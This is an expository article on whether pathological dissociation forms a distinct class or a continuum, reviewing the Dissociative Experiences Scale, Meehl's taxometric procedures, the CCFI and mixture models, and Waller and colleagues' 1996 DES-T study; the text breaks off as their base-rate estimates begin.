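# Is pathological dissociation a distinct type or a continuum? The taxometric evidence

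## Dissociation, absorption and the questionnaire that measures them

Dissociation is a disruption in the usual integration of memory, identity, consciousness and perception. Psychologists use the word for experiences ranging from not hearing the phone ring while watching a film to finding oneself in a part of town with no memory of travelling there. Since the late nineteenth century, researchers have disagreed about whether severe experiences differ from mild ones only in degree, so that everybody has a place on a single scale, or whether the people who have severe ones form a separate class. Waller, Putnam and Carlson (1996), in *Types of Dissociation and Dissociative Types*, argued from a statistical analysis of questionnaire answers that the class exists.

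### The range of experiences

Absorption is deep involvement in a film, task or daydream, and it is common in healthy people. The American Psychiatric Association's public guide *What Are Dissociative Disorders?* lists daydreaming, getting lost in a book and "highway hypnosis" as mild, everyday forms of dissociation, in which a person temporarily loses touch with their surroundings.

Pathological dissociation refers to the severe forms of dissociation. One is amnesia well beyond ordinary forgetting. It usually covers a particular event or period, though in rare cases people forget their whole identity and life history. Another is depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from one's own mind or body; some people feel they are watching themselves from outside. Derealization is a feeling of detachment from one's surroundings, so that other people and objects seem unreal. During depersonalization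 or derealization, people still know that the experience is unusual, which is partly why it is distressing.

Altered identity has attracted more attention and argument than any other form of dissociation. Dissociative identity disorder (DID) is the diagnosis for people who have two or more distinct identity states, called alters, along with memory gaps. It was called multiple personality disorder (MPD) until 1994, and older studies use that term. In the World Health Organization's definition, which the French medical catalogue CISMeF's *Dissociative identity disorder* reproduces, each state has its own way of perceiving and relating to the self, the body and the world, and at least two of the states repeatedly take control of what the person does. The American Psychiatric Association guide quotes the Sidran Institute, a trauma organisation, as saying that the alters, however different they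 feel, are "manifestations of a single, whole person".

### Janet, James and Prince

The French philosopher and psychologist Pierre Janet set out the first thorough theory of dissociation in his 1889 doctoral thesis. Dorahy and van der Hart (2006), in *Fable or Fact?*, summarise it as a theory of divided personality, in which a healthy mind binds ideas, feelings and actions together. Illness, exhaustion or, most often, the violent emotion of a trauma can make this binding fail, and whatever is left out forms a smaller part of the personality with its own sense of self. The person has amnesia if the division is complete, and intrusions such as tics if one part encroaches on the other.

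Janet's evidence came from patients with hysteria, a diagnosis that then covered much of what clinicians now call dissociative disorder. The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), retold an experiment with one of them, Lucie. Janet hypnotised her, covered her lap with numbered cards and told her that on waking she would not see any card whose number was a multiple of three. Awake, she reported only the other cards. Janet then had someone keep her busy in conversation while he asked for an answer in writing, and her hand wrote that the only cards there were 12, 18, 9 and so on. To James this looked like two consciousnesses dividing one stock of knowledge between them. However, Lucie was a highly suggestible patient doing roughly what a doctor had suggested. James considered faking as an explanation for some similar demonstrations, but thought it "usually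 very shallow".

According to Waller and colleagues, Janet saw clinical dissociation as a discontinuity in awareness that healthy people rarely experience, while James and the New England physician Morton Prince held that everyone dissociates to some degree. James described a young man in perfect health who wrote with a planchette, a small board that carries a pencil. James could prick the writing hand hard without the man noticing, although the writing included complaints of pain. Still, the *Principles* is more tentative than the later summary suggests. James wrote that how far such splitting exists in each of us "is a problem".

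A later chapter of the same book, available on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, describes a much more ordinary kind of division. James observed that people have as many "social selves" as there are groups whose opinion they care about. For example, a boy who is demure with his parents swears and swaggers among his friends. James considered this, in practice, a division of the man into several selves, although the example involves no memory loss.

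Part of the disagreement is over what counts as dissociation. Janet distinguished dissociation proper, the division of the personality, from lapses of attention and other narrowings of consciousness that often accompany it. Dorahy and van der Hart complain that their field had lost this distinction over the preceding forty years. If absorption counts as dissociation, nearly everyone dissociates a little and a continuum seems obvious. Janet's claim about healthy people becomes far more plausible when absorption is excluded. By the 1980s most investigators assumed a continuum and designed their questionnaires accordingly.

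### The Dissociative Experiences Scale

The most widely used of those questionnaires is the Dissociative Experiences Scale (DES), which Eve Bernstein Carlson and Frank Putnam published in 1986. They wanted a quick way to screen patients for dissociative disorders and a score that researchers could use. They adapted some of its 28 items from an unpublished amnesia questionnaire by David Caul and Cornelia Wilbur, and others from an interview that clinicians taught at an annual workshop on multiple personality. The rest came from interviews with patients and long clinical experience. In *An Update on the Dissociative Experiences Scale* (1993), Carlson and Putnam explain that they left out sudden changes of mood or impulse because patients with mood disorders would have scored high due to those disorders rather than dissociation. They also worded the items so that no experience would sound shameful,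 and most begin with "Some people".

For each item, respondents give the percentage of the time they have the experience, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), ignoring anything that happened under the influence of alcohol or drugs. On the original form they marked a point on a 10-centimetre line, and the scorer measured its position. On the 1993 revision, the DES-II, they circle a number in steps of ten. The overall score is the average of the 28 answers, so it also runs from 0 to 100. People who filled in the questionnaire twice, four to eight weeks apart, tended to get similar scores, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.96.

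Very different answers can produce the same average score. Suppose one person answers 35 to eight items about absorption and 0 to everything else, while another answers 70 to four items about amnesia and 0 to everything else. Both score 10, but a clinician would worry only about the second. A single answer can also mislead. One item is about finding new things among one's belongings and not remembering buying them, and Carlson and Putnam imagine a client who endorses it because his wife sometimes buys him shirts.

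Even so, total scores separate diagnostic groups in roughly the order a clinician would expect. Waller and colleagues pooled data from 1,574 people at seven research sites in the United States and Canada. They used averages that give little weight to extreme scores and a matching measure of spread, similar to a standard deviation.

| Group in the pooled sample of Waller and colleagues | People | Typical DES score | Spread |
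|---|---|---|---|
| Adults without a diagnosis | 415 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Anxiety disorders | 97 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| College students aged 18 to 22 | 108 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Affective (mood) disorders | 101 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Eating disorders | 120 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| Schizophrenia | 61 | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| Dissociative disorders other than MPD | 117 | 29.3 | 19.1 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 116 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
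| MPD (now DID) | 228 | 44.6 | 21.2 |

Average scores for patients with MPD and patients with post-traumatic stress disorder differ by about 14 points, but scores within each group typically vary by around 20, so the groups overlap heavily. Averages also vary between studies. *The severity of dissociation and dissociative phenomena in non-affective psychosis*, a meta-analysis, found a mean of 21.3 for psychosis without a mood disorder, but results differed widely across the studies it included. In the Carlson and Putnam review, student samples averaged from 11.8 to 23.8, compared with 3.7 to 7.8 for adults in general. Carlson and Putnam thought it likely that young people have more of these experiences, are more willing to admit to them, and are quicker to see a match between their own lives and the wording of an item.

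Clinicians commonly use a cutoff of 30 for screening. In a multicentre study of psychiatric patients, this cutoff correctly classified 74% of those with MPD and 80% of those without it. Because MPD is uncommon even among psychiatric patients, most of those who score 30 or higher don't have it. By one projection, only 17% would, and many of the others would have post-traumatic stress disorder or a different dissociative disorder.

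Researchers have also asked whether the 28 items measure one thing or several. The usual tool is factor analysis, which groups items by how closely people's answers to them rise and fall together. It has most often produced three groups, or factors:

- Absorption, as in becoming so caught up in a film or television story that one is unaware of other events nearby.
- Amnesia, as in finding oneself in a place with no idea how one got there.
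- Depersonalization and derealization, as in seeming to stand next to oneself and watch oneself act.

The pattern is common but not consistent. Černis, Beierl and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective and assessment measure for common dissociative experiences*, collected 28 factor analyses of the adult DES. Absorption was a factor in 19 of them, depersonalization in 18 and some kind of memory problem in about half. Seven found only one factor, which some researchers interpret as a single continuum. Individual items also shift between factors. For example, the item about acting so differently in two situations that one feels almost like two people could describe James's swaggering boy or, in a mild way, a person with alters. In the largest analysis that Carlson and Putnam report, it grouped with the absorption items.

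Carlson and Putnam themselves acknowledge that the three factors may reflect little more than how rare each experience is, with the common ones grouped as "absorption" and the rarest as "amnesia". When Niels Waller reanalysed their data and corrected for the fact that most people answer close to zero, he found only one factor. Average answers also give the rarity explanation some support. In *Improving the psychometric properties of the dissociative experiences scale (DES-II)*, Saggino, Molinengo and colleagues (2020) tested 316 Italians without a psychiatric diagnosis, more than a third of them prisoners. The average was 29.4 for missing part of what someone had said and 21.6 for losing oneself in a film, but only 5.7 for finding oneself in clothes one doesn't remember putting on. The averages fit the explanation only roughly, however. Finding oneself somewhere with no idea how one got there,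 which is a form of amnesia, should be rarer than watching oneself from outside, but it averaged 11.0 compared with 8.9.

### Kinds of experience and kinds of people

A taxon is a class with a real boundary, as opposed to a range marked off on a continuum for convenience. Waller and colleagues use meningitis as an example. A healthy person can wake with a stiff neck after sleeping badly, so the symptoms may leave a doctor unsure, but the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Height, by contrast, is a continuum. We could define tall people as those over 185 centimetres, but nothing changes at that height, and 180 would work as well. The DES cutoff of 30 is also a line drawn for convenience. It gave the most accurate predictions, and it would be just as useful to a clinic if there were no taxon.

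Intermediate cases don't rule out a taxon. *Fact Sheet IV*, from the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation (ISSTD), describes a partial form of DID in which one personality is nearly always in charge and the others intrude only now and then. This form could be a point on a continuum, but it could equally be a mild case of a distinct condition, in the way that some cases of meningitis are mild.

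Discussions of dissociation often confuse two questions. One is whether there are two kinds of dissociative experience, so that amnesia and depersonalization differ from absorption in nature and not just in strength. The other is whether there are two kinds of people, those prone to the pathological experiences and those who are not.

Whether two experiences differ in kind and whether people fall into distinct groups are separate questions. Swimming and running are different kinds of activity, but ability in each varies by degree, with no natural point dividing swimmers from non-swimmers. Conversely, body temperature is a single scale, but the people measured on it may include a distinct class who have an infection. Janet drew a distinction on both questions, holding that divided personality differs from a lapse of attention and that healthy people rarely have it. This may be one reason the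 two questions are so easy to confuse.

The claim about people also concerns only chronic dissociation. Waller and colleagues distinguish people who have dissociative states chronically from those who do not, and they allow that passing states may be fairly common in psychiatric patients. Someone outside the class may therefore still have moments of unreality.

Factor analysis can help answer only the first question, at best, because it groups items rather than people. It could find one factor or three whether the people answering form two classes or a continuum. Waller and colleagues used a different method and answered yes to both questions, choosing eight DES items (the DES-T) as markers of the class. A critic can accept their answer to the first question and still reject their answer to the second.

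## How taxometric analysis tells a type from a continuum

The American psychologist Paul Meehl developed taxometric analysis, the method that Waller and colleagues used. In the 1960s he suspected that people liable to schizophrenia form a distinct class, and he wanted a way to check this even though no single symptom or test could identify its members.

Plotting everyone's scores and looking for two humps can miss two groups that differ a great deal. If two equally large groups each have a bell-shaped spread of scores, and their averages lie two standard deviations apart, the pooled scores still form one broad hump. Meehl looked instead at how several measures relate to one another.

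### Why mixing two groups produces a correlation

The meningitis example that Waller and colleagues take from Meehl also shows how the method works. Patients typically have a high fever and a painfully stiff neck, but among patients, those with higher fevers don't tend to have stiffer necks. The two symptoms are also unrelated among people without meningitis, a few of whom have a stiff neck or a fever for some other reason.

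When both groups are combined in one sample, someone with a high fever is probably a patient, and therefore probably has a stiff neck as well. The symptoms are now correlated, but only because the sample contains two kinds of people.

Meehl expressed this as an equation, the general covariance mixture theorem. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is zero if they are unrelated, and dividing it by the spread of the two quantities gives the more familiar correlation. For two indicators x and y, meaning two observed measures such as temperature and neck stiffness, the theorem is:

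cov(xy) = P cov_t(xy) + Q cov_c(xy) + PQ(x_t − x_c)(y_t − y_c)

- cov(xy) is the covariance of the two indicators in the whole sample.
- P is the base rate, the share of the sample that belongs to the taxon. Q is 1 − P, the share that belongs to the complement, which is everyone else.
- cov_t(xy) and cov_c(xy) are the covariances within the taxon and within the complement.
- x_t and x_c are the average values of x in the taxon and in the complement, and y_t and y_c are the same averages for y.

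The first two terms come from covariance within each group, which taxometricians call nuisance covariance. The third comes from mixing the groups. In the meningitis example the first two terms are zero, so the third accounts for the whole covariance.

If taxon members average 2 points higher on both indicators, and the indicators do not covary within either group, the covariance in the whole sample is PQ × 2 × 2, or 4PQ. For the correlations below, each indicator also has a variance of 1 within each group, so 2 points is two standard deviations.

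| Base rate P | Covariance in the whole sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.033 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

If the symptom differences between the two groups stay the same, they produce about an eighth as much covariance when one person in thirty belongs to the taxon as when half do.

A correlation of 0.50 is not by itself evidence of a taxon, because a continuum can produce the same correlation. If meningitis were a matter of degree, people with more of it would have both more fever and more stiffness. To tell a taxon from a continuum, we need to see how the relationship changes from one part of the sample to another.

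### Where the hill comes from

Suppose a third symptom, sensitivity to light, also separates patients from healthy people. We line everyone up from least to most sensitive and cut the line into slices. The theorem applies within each slice, but P is now the share of patients in that slice.

The least sensitive slice contains hardly any patients. If 5% of the people in it are patients, the covariance between fever and stiffness is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.19. The covariance rises to 0.75 in a slice that is 25% patients and to 1.00 in one that is half patients. In more sensitive slices, patients outnumber healthy people and the covariance falls again, to 0.75 at 75% patients and 0.19 at 95%. Plotted from the least to the most sensitive slice, these values form a hill.

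A continuum has no separate groups, so the mix of groups can't change from slice to slice. With bell-shaped scores and the same overall correlation of 0.50, the covariance would be 0.50 in every slice, and the plot would be a flat line.

Rare taxa are hard to detect because the peak of the curve moves to the edge of the sample. The peak always lies where taxon members and others are equally common. If half of a sample of 600 belong to the taxon, the peak is in the middle, with 300 people on either side. If only 20 belong, they don't make up half of a slice until very far up the line, and only about seven people lie beyond that point to form the right-hand side of the curve. The researcher therefore sees a curve that rises at the end and may never come down. Heavily skewed items can produce the same shape without any taxon.

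Weak indicators flatten the hill too. The theorem multiplies the two mean differences together, so if each falls from 2 to 1.25, the peak falls from 1.00 to 0.39. Nuisance covariance instead raises the whole curve. If fever and stiffness had a covariance of 0.3 within both groups, every point would rise by 0.3. That hardly matters for a peak of 1.00, but in a whole sample with a base rate of 0.033, nuisance covariance would contribute 0.30 to the covariance between the two indicators and the taxon only 0.13.

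Ruscio and Wang give rough minimum requirements based on simulations: at least 300 people, at least 50 of them in the taxon, and a base rate of at least 0.10. Each indicator should have at least four possible values and separate the groups by at least 1.25 standard deviations, and indicators should correlate at no more than 0.30 within each group. A study that falls short on one requirement can partly make up for it on another. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues note in *Categories or dimensions?* (2026) that the number of taxon members matters more than their proportion, so a large sample can help make up for a low base rate. At a base rate of 0.033, a sample needs about 1,500 people to include 50 members.

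### MAXCOV, MAXSLOPE and MAMBAC

Slicing the sample and plotting covariances is called MAXCOV, for "maximum covariance". It needs at least three indicators, one for sorting people and two whose covariance the researcher calculates. With more than three, the researcher can sort by the sum of all the remaining indicators or by each of them in turn. Eight questionnaire items give 28 curves the first way and 168 the second.

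The peak of a MAXCOV curve also marks what Meehl called the hitmax cut, the point on the sorting indicator where dividing the sample puts the fewest people in the wrong group. A continuum has no such point because it has no separate groups.

MAXSLOPE, for "maximum slope", needs only two indicators. The researcher plots one against the other, with a dot for each person, and fits a smooth line that can bend to follow the dots. In the meningitis example, the dots form two overlapping clouds, with healthy people at the bottom left and patients at the top right. Within each cloud, temperature doesn't help predict neck stiffness, so the line is nearly flat. The line climbs between the clouds, because a slightly higher temperature makes it much more likely that the person is a patient. This gives it an S shape, steepest where the two groups are equally common. If the indicators measure a continuum,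 the line is roughly straight.

MAMBAC stands for "mean above minus below a cut". It also needs two indicators, and the steps are as follows:

1. Sort everyone by the first indicator, say temperature.
2. Choose a cut near the low end, and work out the average neck stiffness of the people above it and of those below it.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Move the cut up a little and repeat until it nears the high end, then plot all the differences.

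A taxon produces a hill here as well, because the difference in average stiffness is largest when the cut falls between the two groups. Suppose temperature perfectly sorts 50 patients from 50 healthy people. With the cut between the groups, the difference is the full 2 points. If we lower the cut so that 25 healthy people join the patients above it, they bring down the average there and the difference shrinks to 1.33. Raising the cut also shrinks the difference, because patients then fall into the lower group and pull its average up.

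If the trait is a continuum, the curve is high at both ends and lowest in the middle. Wherever we put the cut, people above it have more of the trait than people below it, but the difference is greatest when one side contains only the most extreme people.

The next table gives the expected values for two imaginary samples. In the first, half the people belong to a taxon that scores two standard deviations higher on every indicator. In the second, people vary along a continuum, with the same overall variances and the same correlation of 0.50 between indicators.

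| Procedure and quantity plotted | Taxon: middle of the sample | Taxon: near the top | Continuum: middle of the sample | Continuum: near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXCOV: covariance | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MAXSLOPE: slope | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MAMBAC: difference in averages | 1.37 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.43 |

"Near the top" means the point with 8% of the sample above it. The overall correlation alone can't distinguish the two samples, but all three curves differ in shape between them. MAXCOV and MAXSLOPE give identical figures here because both depend on the share of taxon members at each point.

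### MAXEIG, L-Mode and the use of several procedures

Researchers later added other procedures, including MAXEIG ("maximum eigenvalue"), a variant of MAXCOV that replaces separate slices with overlapping windows, each typically sharing 90% of its people with the next. Within each window, it combines the covariances among all the remaining indicators into a single number, the largest eigenvalue, which is high when those indicators vary together strongly. A taxon again produces a peak, while a continuum produces a roughly flat line.

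L-Mode ("latent mode") comes closest to simply looking for two humps. The researcher uses factor analysis to combine all the indicators into one score per person and then plots the distribution of those scores, which normally has one hump if the trait is a continuum. Combining the indicators makes two groups easier to see because chance variation in the separate indicators partly cancels out. For example, if two groups differ by two standard deviations on each of four indicators that are unrelated within the groups, they differ by four standard deviations on the average of the four, and two humps that no single indicator showed become obvious.

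Meehl decided between a type and a continuum by checking whether several procedures agreed, not by using significance tests. He wanted researchers to trust a result only if the procedures agreed, ideally across different samples and measures too. Agreement supports a result only if the procedures are different enough. MAXCOV and MAXEIG give such similar results that Ruscio and Wang advise against using one to check the other.

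Early studies also compared estimates of the base rate, the proportion of people who belong to the taxon. Each procedure produces an estimate, and these should be similar if a taxon exists. Waller and colleagues counted such agreement as support for a dissociative taxon. But estimates can also agree when there is no taxon. Ruscio and Wang analysed an artificial sample of 600 people generated from a continuum. The base rate estimate was 0.61 from MAMBAC and 0.58 from MAXEIG. Ruscio and Wang conclude that there is no evidence-based way to use these estimates to tell categories from continua.

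### The probability that a person belongs to the taxon

Once researchers accept that a taxon exists, they can estimate each person's membership probability, the chance from 0 to 1 that this person belongs to it. The calculation starts with a series of MAXCOV analyses in which single items take turns as the sorting indicator. These give a hitmax cut for each item, and from the results the researcher estimates how often taxon members and others score above it. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, then combines a person's answers:

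probability = P × T / (P × T + Q × C)

Here T is the probability that a taxon member would give this person's pattern of answers, and C is the probability that someone in the complement would. If the items are unrelated within each group, each probability is the product of that group's rates for the separate items.

For example, suppose the base rate is 0.1 and there are eight items. Taxon members score above the cut on any given item 80% of the time, and other people 10% of the time. Someone above the cut on three items has a membership probability of 0.03. With four items it is 0.53, and with five it is 0.98. Each additional item multiplies the odds by 36, so only people with exactly four have intermediate probabilities, and they are less than 1% of the sample. This is why the probabilities should cluster near 0 and 1 if there is a taxon. Researchers usually assign anyone with a probability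 of 0.50 or above to the taxon.

Waller and colleagues cite simulations in which this kind of clustering distinguished real taxa from pseudotaxa, which are apparent taxa that sampling or measurement can produce when the underlying variable is continuous. When researchers had divided a continuum at some score, more of the probabilities fell in between.

However, the formula is based on the assumption that a taxon exists. With the rates in the example, a person with five items gets 0.98 whether or not there are two kinds of people, because the multiplication quickly moves the probability towards 0 or 1. Any set of items that the calculation treats as strong, independent evidence should therefore produce some clustering. A plot with nearly everyone at 0 or 1 is weaker support for a taxon than it appears.

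Precise probabilities for individuals also require large samples, ideally about 1,000 people according to Waller and colleagues. They therefore used a simple cutoff on the total score for one of their estimates of the base rate.

### From judging curves by eye to simulating them

For the first few decades, researchers decided between a taxon and a continuum by looking at the curves. Meehl and his colleague Leslie Yonce published typical examples from 700 artificial data sets, and others compared their own plots with them. Waller and colleagues report that in Meehl and Yonce's tests, people with no training in psychological measurement recognised MAMBAC plots from taxonic data more than 95% of the time.

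The artificial data sets had bell-shaped scores, but real answers to questions about unusual experiences pile up near zero. Ruscio and Wang argue that visual judgments were often highly ambiguous, which gave confirmation bias too much influence. Some studies took precautions. *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity*, for example, used 24 raters who knew neither the study's design nor its hypotheses to judge the MAXSLOPE curves. Blinding can prevent wishful thinking, but raters still need to know what a continuum would look like in equally skewed data.

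John Ruscio and colleagues addressed this in 2007 by simulating data to compare with the real sample. The researcher generates two large artificial populations, one continuous and one made up of a taxon and its complement. Both have the same number of indicators as the real sample, similar correlations and similar score distributions, including any skew. The researcher then draws many samples of the original size from each population, runs the same procedures on all of them, and checks which set of curves the real one resembles more closely.

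The Comparison Curve Fit Index (CCFI) turns that resemblance into a number. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, a study of German adolescents, shows current practice. Its authors generated two populations of 100,000 for the comparison and drew 100 samples from each. They measured the typical distance between the real curve and the simulated continuum (FitDim), and between the real curve and the simulated taxon (FitCat), and calculated:

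CCFI = FitDim / (FitDim + FitCat)

Both quantities are distances, so a large FitDim means the continuum fits badly. If the real curve lies 0.06 from the continuum and 0.02 from the taxon, the CCFI is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75, which favours a taxon. A CCFI of 0 means the continuum fits perfectly, 1 means the taxon fits perfectly, and 0.50 means the two fit equally well.

Ruscio and Wang give an example in which the index clearly helps. They generated skewed data from a continuum, with only a few possible values for each indicator. The MAMBAC curve was wavy, the MAXEIG curve was knotty and the L-Mode curve was lumpy. None matched a textbook shape, so reasonable people could have disagreed about how to interpret them. The CCFIs were 0.41, 0.27 and 0.31, and their average of 0.33 correctly indicated a continuum.

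### How far to trust the CCFI

CCFI values close to 0.50 do not justify a conclusion either way, but researchers have defined this ambiguous range differently. The usual convention was 0.40 to 0.60, and *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* follows it, for example. In simulations, excluding results in that range eliminated most wrong answers. Some later studies use 0.45 to 0.55, which leaves fewer results undecided but allows more errors. A CCFI of 0.42 is therefore inconclusive under the first convention but evidence for a continuum under the second.

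Researchers don't always keep to either range. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* reports an average CCFI of 0.372 for students' achievement goals and treats it as ambiguous, partly because the three procedures disagreed. Separate analyses of each kind of goal gave averages between 0.24 and 0.28.

Ruscio and Wang recommend averaging the CCFIs from several procedures, which gave the best results of the approaches that Ruscio and colleagues had tested. They report that the index was highly accurate in simulations of a wide range of difficult conditions, and that it can detect a taxon even when the groups are very unequal in size. This is better evidence than earlier methods had, but Ruscio helped develop the index and run most of these simulations. Ruscio and Wang also reviewed 37 taxometric studies published between 2011 and 2016 and found that all of them had used Ruscio's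 software.

The index also depends on the assumed size of the taxon. To generate the taxonic population, the researcher first has to assign people in the real sample to one group or the other, using a diagnosis, a cutoff or an assumed base rate, and a different assignment produces a different comparison. In *Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence*, a study of a community sample, the CCFI from L-Mode was 0.19 at first. Specifying a base rate of 0.07 raised it to 0.41 and raised the CCFI from MAXCOV from 0.14 to 0.32. Both values still lean towards a continuum, but under the older convention the L-Mode result had gone from clear to ambiguous. A rare condition would be expected to have a base rate about this low, so the assumption matters most when the sample contains few possible members of the taxon.

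A more recent technique, the CCFI profile, avoids having to choose one base rate. It repeats the comparison for a range of taxon sizes, by default 39 sizes from 2.5% to 97.5% of the population. If there is a taxon, the CCFI should peak near its true size. Ruscio and Wang tested the technique on a deliberately difficult artificial sample of 350 people, a quarter of whom belonged to a taxon. The profile gave an overall CCFI of 0.64, correctly indicating a taxon, and put its size at 34%, which is too high but closer than the estimate from the ordinary analysis. MAXEIG on its own gave a CCFI of 0.54, which is ambiguous under both conventions.

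Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2011), in *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, found that studies using simulated comparison data reported taxa much less often. But these data imitate the sample as researchers assembled it, so they can't be used to tell whether it was assembled badly. In simulations by Toffalini and colleagues, merging separately recruited patients and healthy people consistently made a continuum look like a taxon.

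### The alternative: mixture models

Other statisticians prefer to compare how well explicit models fit the data. The simplest model of classes is latent class analysis. The researcher specifies a number of classes, and the computer finds the class sizes and the typical answers in each class that make the observed data most likely. The model assumes that items are unrelated within a class, just as fever and stiffness are unrelated among patients. The researcher repeats the analysis with two, three, four or more classes and picks the number that fits best after a penalty for complexity.

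Used alone, this method is biased towards finding classes. If the trait is a continuum, items will still be correlated within any broad class, because some of its members have more of the trait than others. The model can account for this only by adding classes, such as low, medium and high. Lubke and Neale, who work on mixture models, warn of this problem. They add that an analysis that allows only continua may find too many of them if the sample contains distinct groups.

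Their solution is the factor mixture model, which allows for classes, continua or both. For dissociation, such a model could include a class of people with pathological dissociation that ranges from mild to extreme. In Lubke and Neale's simulations, comparing the fit of different factor mixture models usually identified the correct structure.

The strongest reason to prefer mixture models is their flexibility. Taxometric analysis tests for two groups, and although it tolerates some variation in severity within them, it works best when the indicators are nearly unrelated inside each group. That is plausible for fever and stiff necks, but less obviously true of amnesia and depersonalization in patients with DID, because a severe case might well involve more of both. A factor mixture model can estimate how the indicators are related within each group, and it can also allow for three classes.

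Lubke and Miller (2014), in *Does nature have joints worth carving?*, make a broader criticism that also applies to mixture models. Whether an analysis finds a type or a continuum depends on how common the symptoms are in the sample and on whether the sample comes from a clinic or the general population. With a questionnaire like the DES, analyses of hospital patients and students could reach different conclusions even if both were technically sound. Each method also makes its own assumptions and requires different prior knowledge about the symptoms. Lubke and Miller advise researchers to choose the method that makes the best use of what they already know.

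Defenders of taxometrics reply that it tests whether categories exist, while many alternatives assume they do. Toffalini and colleagues object that clustering algorithms, which sort people into groups by similarity, impose categories on the data and tend to find too many when the scores have realistic distributions. This is a good argument against clustering and against latent class analysis on its own. It is weaker against factor mixture models, since these include a pure continuum among the options. However, the researcher must still specify each of these models in detail, and a wrong assumption about the shape of the continuum can make a model with an extra class fit better.

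A taxometric analysis mainly tests whether there is a taxon, whereas a mixture model describes the classes, including their members' typical answers and how the classes relate to other variables. Some researchers therefore use both. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* combines them to study children's mental models, and the binge eating study used a mixture model to check its taxometric results.

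Neither taxometric analysis nor mixture modeling can reliably detect a taxon that is small or poorly separated from everyone else. Lubke and Neale found that the ability to choose the right mixture model depends on how far apart the classes are and how many people each contains, which are also among the main requirements for a taxometric analysis. If a sample of 600 includes only 20 members of a taxon, both methods have data from only those 20 people to characterize it.

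## The case for a distinct type

In 1996 nobody knew whether a dissociative taxon existed or, if it did, how common it was. If it was rare, a sample of ordinary people would contain too few members to detect it. Waller and colleagues therefore assembled a sample in which about half the people would belong to the taxon if it existed.

Waller and colleagues suspected that the continuum view had become popular because of studies that measured the wrong things. Most of these studies measured absorption or hypnotizability (how easily a person responds to hypnosis), and neither includes the symptoms that define a dissociative disorder. Amnesia looked less continuous. The hypnosis researcher Ernest Hilgard had found that scores for amnesia after hypnosis formed two peaks. He had also found that only some of the most hypnotizable people have a "hidden observer", a part of the mind that seems to register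 what the hypnotized person reports not noticing, much as Lucie's writing hand did. Waller and colleagues acknowledge that two peaks don't prove there are two kinds of people, but nobody had yet tested the continuum view rigorously.

### A sample of extremes

Waller and colleagues drew on a pool of 1,574 people in 11 groups, taking all 228 patients with MPD and 228 of the 415 adults without a diagnosis. If there is a dissociative type, patients with MPD should belong to it and most of the other adults should not. Clinicians had diagnosed the patients without using their results on the DES questionnaire. Nobody had screened the controls for mental disorders.

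The paper repeatedly gives this combined sample as 556, but 228 and 228 make 456. Since the aim was an even split, 456 is probably the right figure.

The design made a taxon as easy as possible to find. It also left out most of the people who might fall between the two extremes, which critics later gave as a reason to distrust the result.

### From 28 items to eight

MAMBAC can produce 756 plots from 28 items, because each item can be used to sort people for each of the others. To keep the number manageable, Waller and colleagues started with 18 items, six from each of the three usual factors, and paired only items from different factors. Two amnesia items might correlate merely because both concern memory, whereas an amnesia item and a depersonalization item have less in common apart from the proposed taxon. Pairing across factors gave 108 pairs, or 216 plots, because each item in a pair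 was used once to sort people.

Waller rated every plot himself, giving it 1 for the hill shape of a taxon, −1 for the valley shape of a continuum and 0 if it was ambiguous. Each item received 12 ratings, so its total could range from −12 to 12, and it needed a total above 6 to be kept. Seven items passed, three from the amnesia factor and four from the depersonalization and derealization factor.

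None of the absorption items passed, and Waller and colleagues interpret their average of −1.14 as a sign that absorption varies by degree. But the scale goes down to −12, so −1.14 is much closer to "ambiguous" than to a clear continuum. Five of the twelve amnesia and depersonalization items also failed, including the one about finding oneself in clothes one doesn't remember putting on. The threshold was deliberately strict, so a failed item could still be a weak marker of a taxon, but the plots still divided the items less neatly than the paper's conclusion implies.

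Waller and colleagues then went back to the ten items they had left out. They combined the seven successful items into a short scale and plotted it against all 28 items in turn. Of the ten, only item 22 produced a clearly taxonic plot, and it became the eighth item of the DES-T. It describes acting so differently in two situations that one feels almost like two people.

The table lists all eight, along with the typical answers of three groups of patients.

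| DES item | Experience | MPD | Other dissociative disorders | Post-traumatic stress disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Finding oneself in a place with no idea how one got there | 30.1 | 12.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | Finding new things among one's belongings and not remembering buying them | 21.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | Seeming to stand next to oneself and watch oneself as if watching another person | 45.7 | 21.6 | 12.7 |
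| 8 | Hearing from others that one sometimes fails to recognise friends or family | 5.2 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| 12 | Feeling that other people, objects and the world are not real | 42.3 | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| 13 | Feeling that one's body does not belong to one | 45.4 | 21.0 | 4.6 |
| 22 | Acting so differently in two situations that one feels almost like two people | 65.6 | 42.3 | 36.1 |
| 27 | Hearing voices inside one's head that give orders or comment on what one is doing | 58.1 | 32.5 | 13.1 |

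Patients with MPD gave their lowest answers to the three amnesia items (3, 5 and 8). This is odd because clinicians now define the condition partly by memory gaps, although people may not notice what they have forgotten. Item 8 seems a poor marker of MPD, since patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) reported it more often than patients with MPD did.

Item 22 received the highest scores in all three groups. Waller and colleagues count it as a sign of altered identity, but in the largest factor analysis that Carlson and Putnam had reviewed three years earlier, it grouped with the absorption items. Whether the DES-T is free of absorption therefore depends on how one interprets this item.

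### Three estimates and a test for extremes

Waller and colleagues next used the eight items to estimate the base rate in the combined sample.

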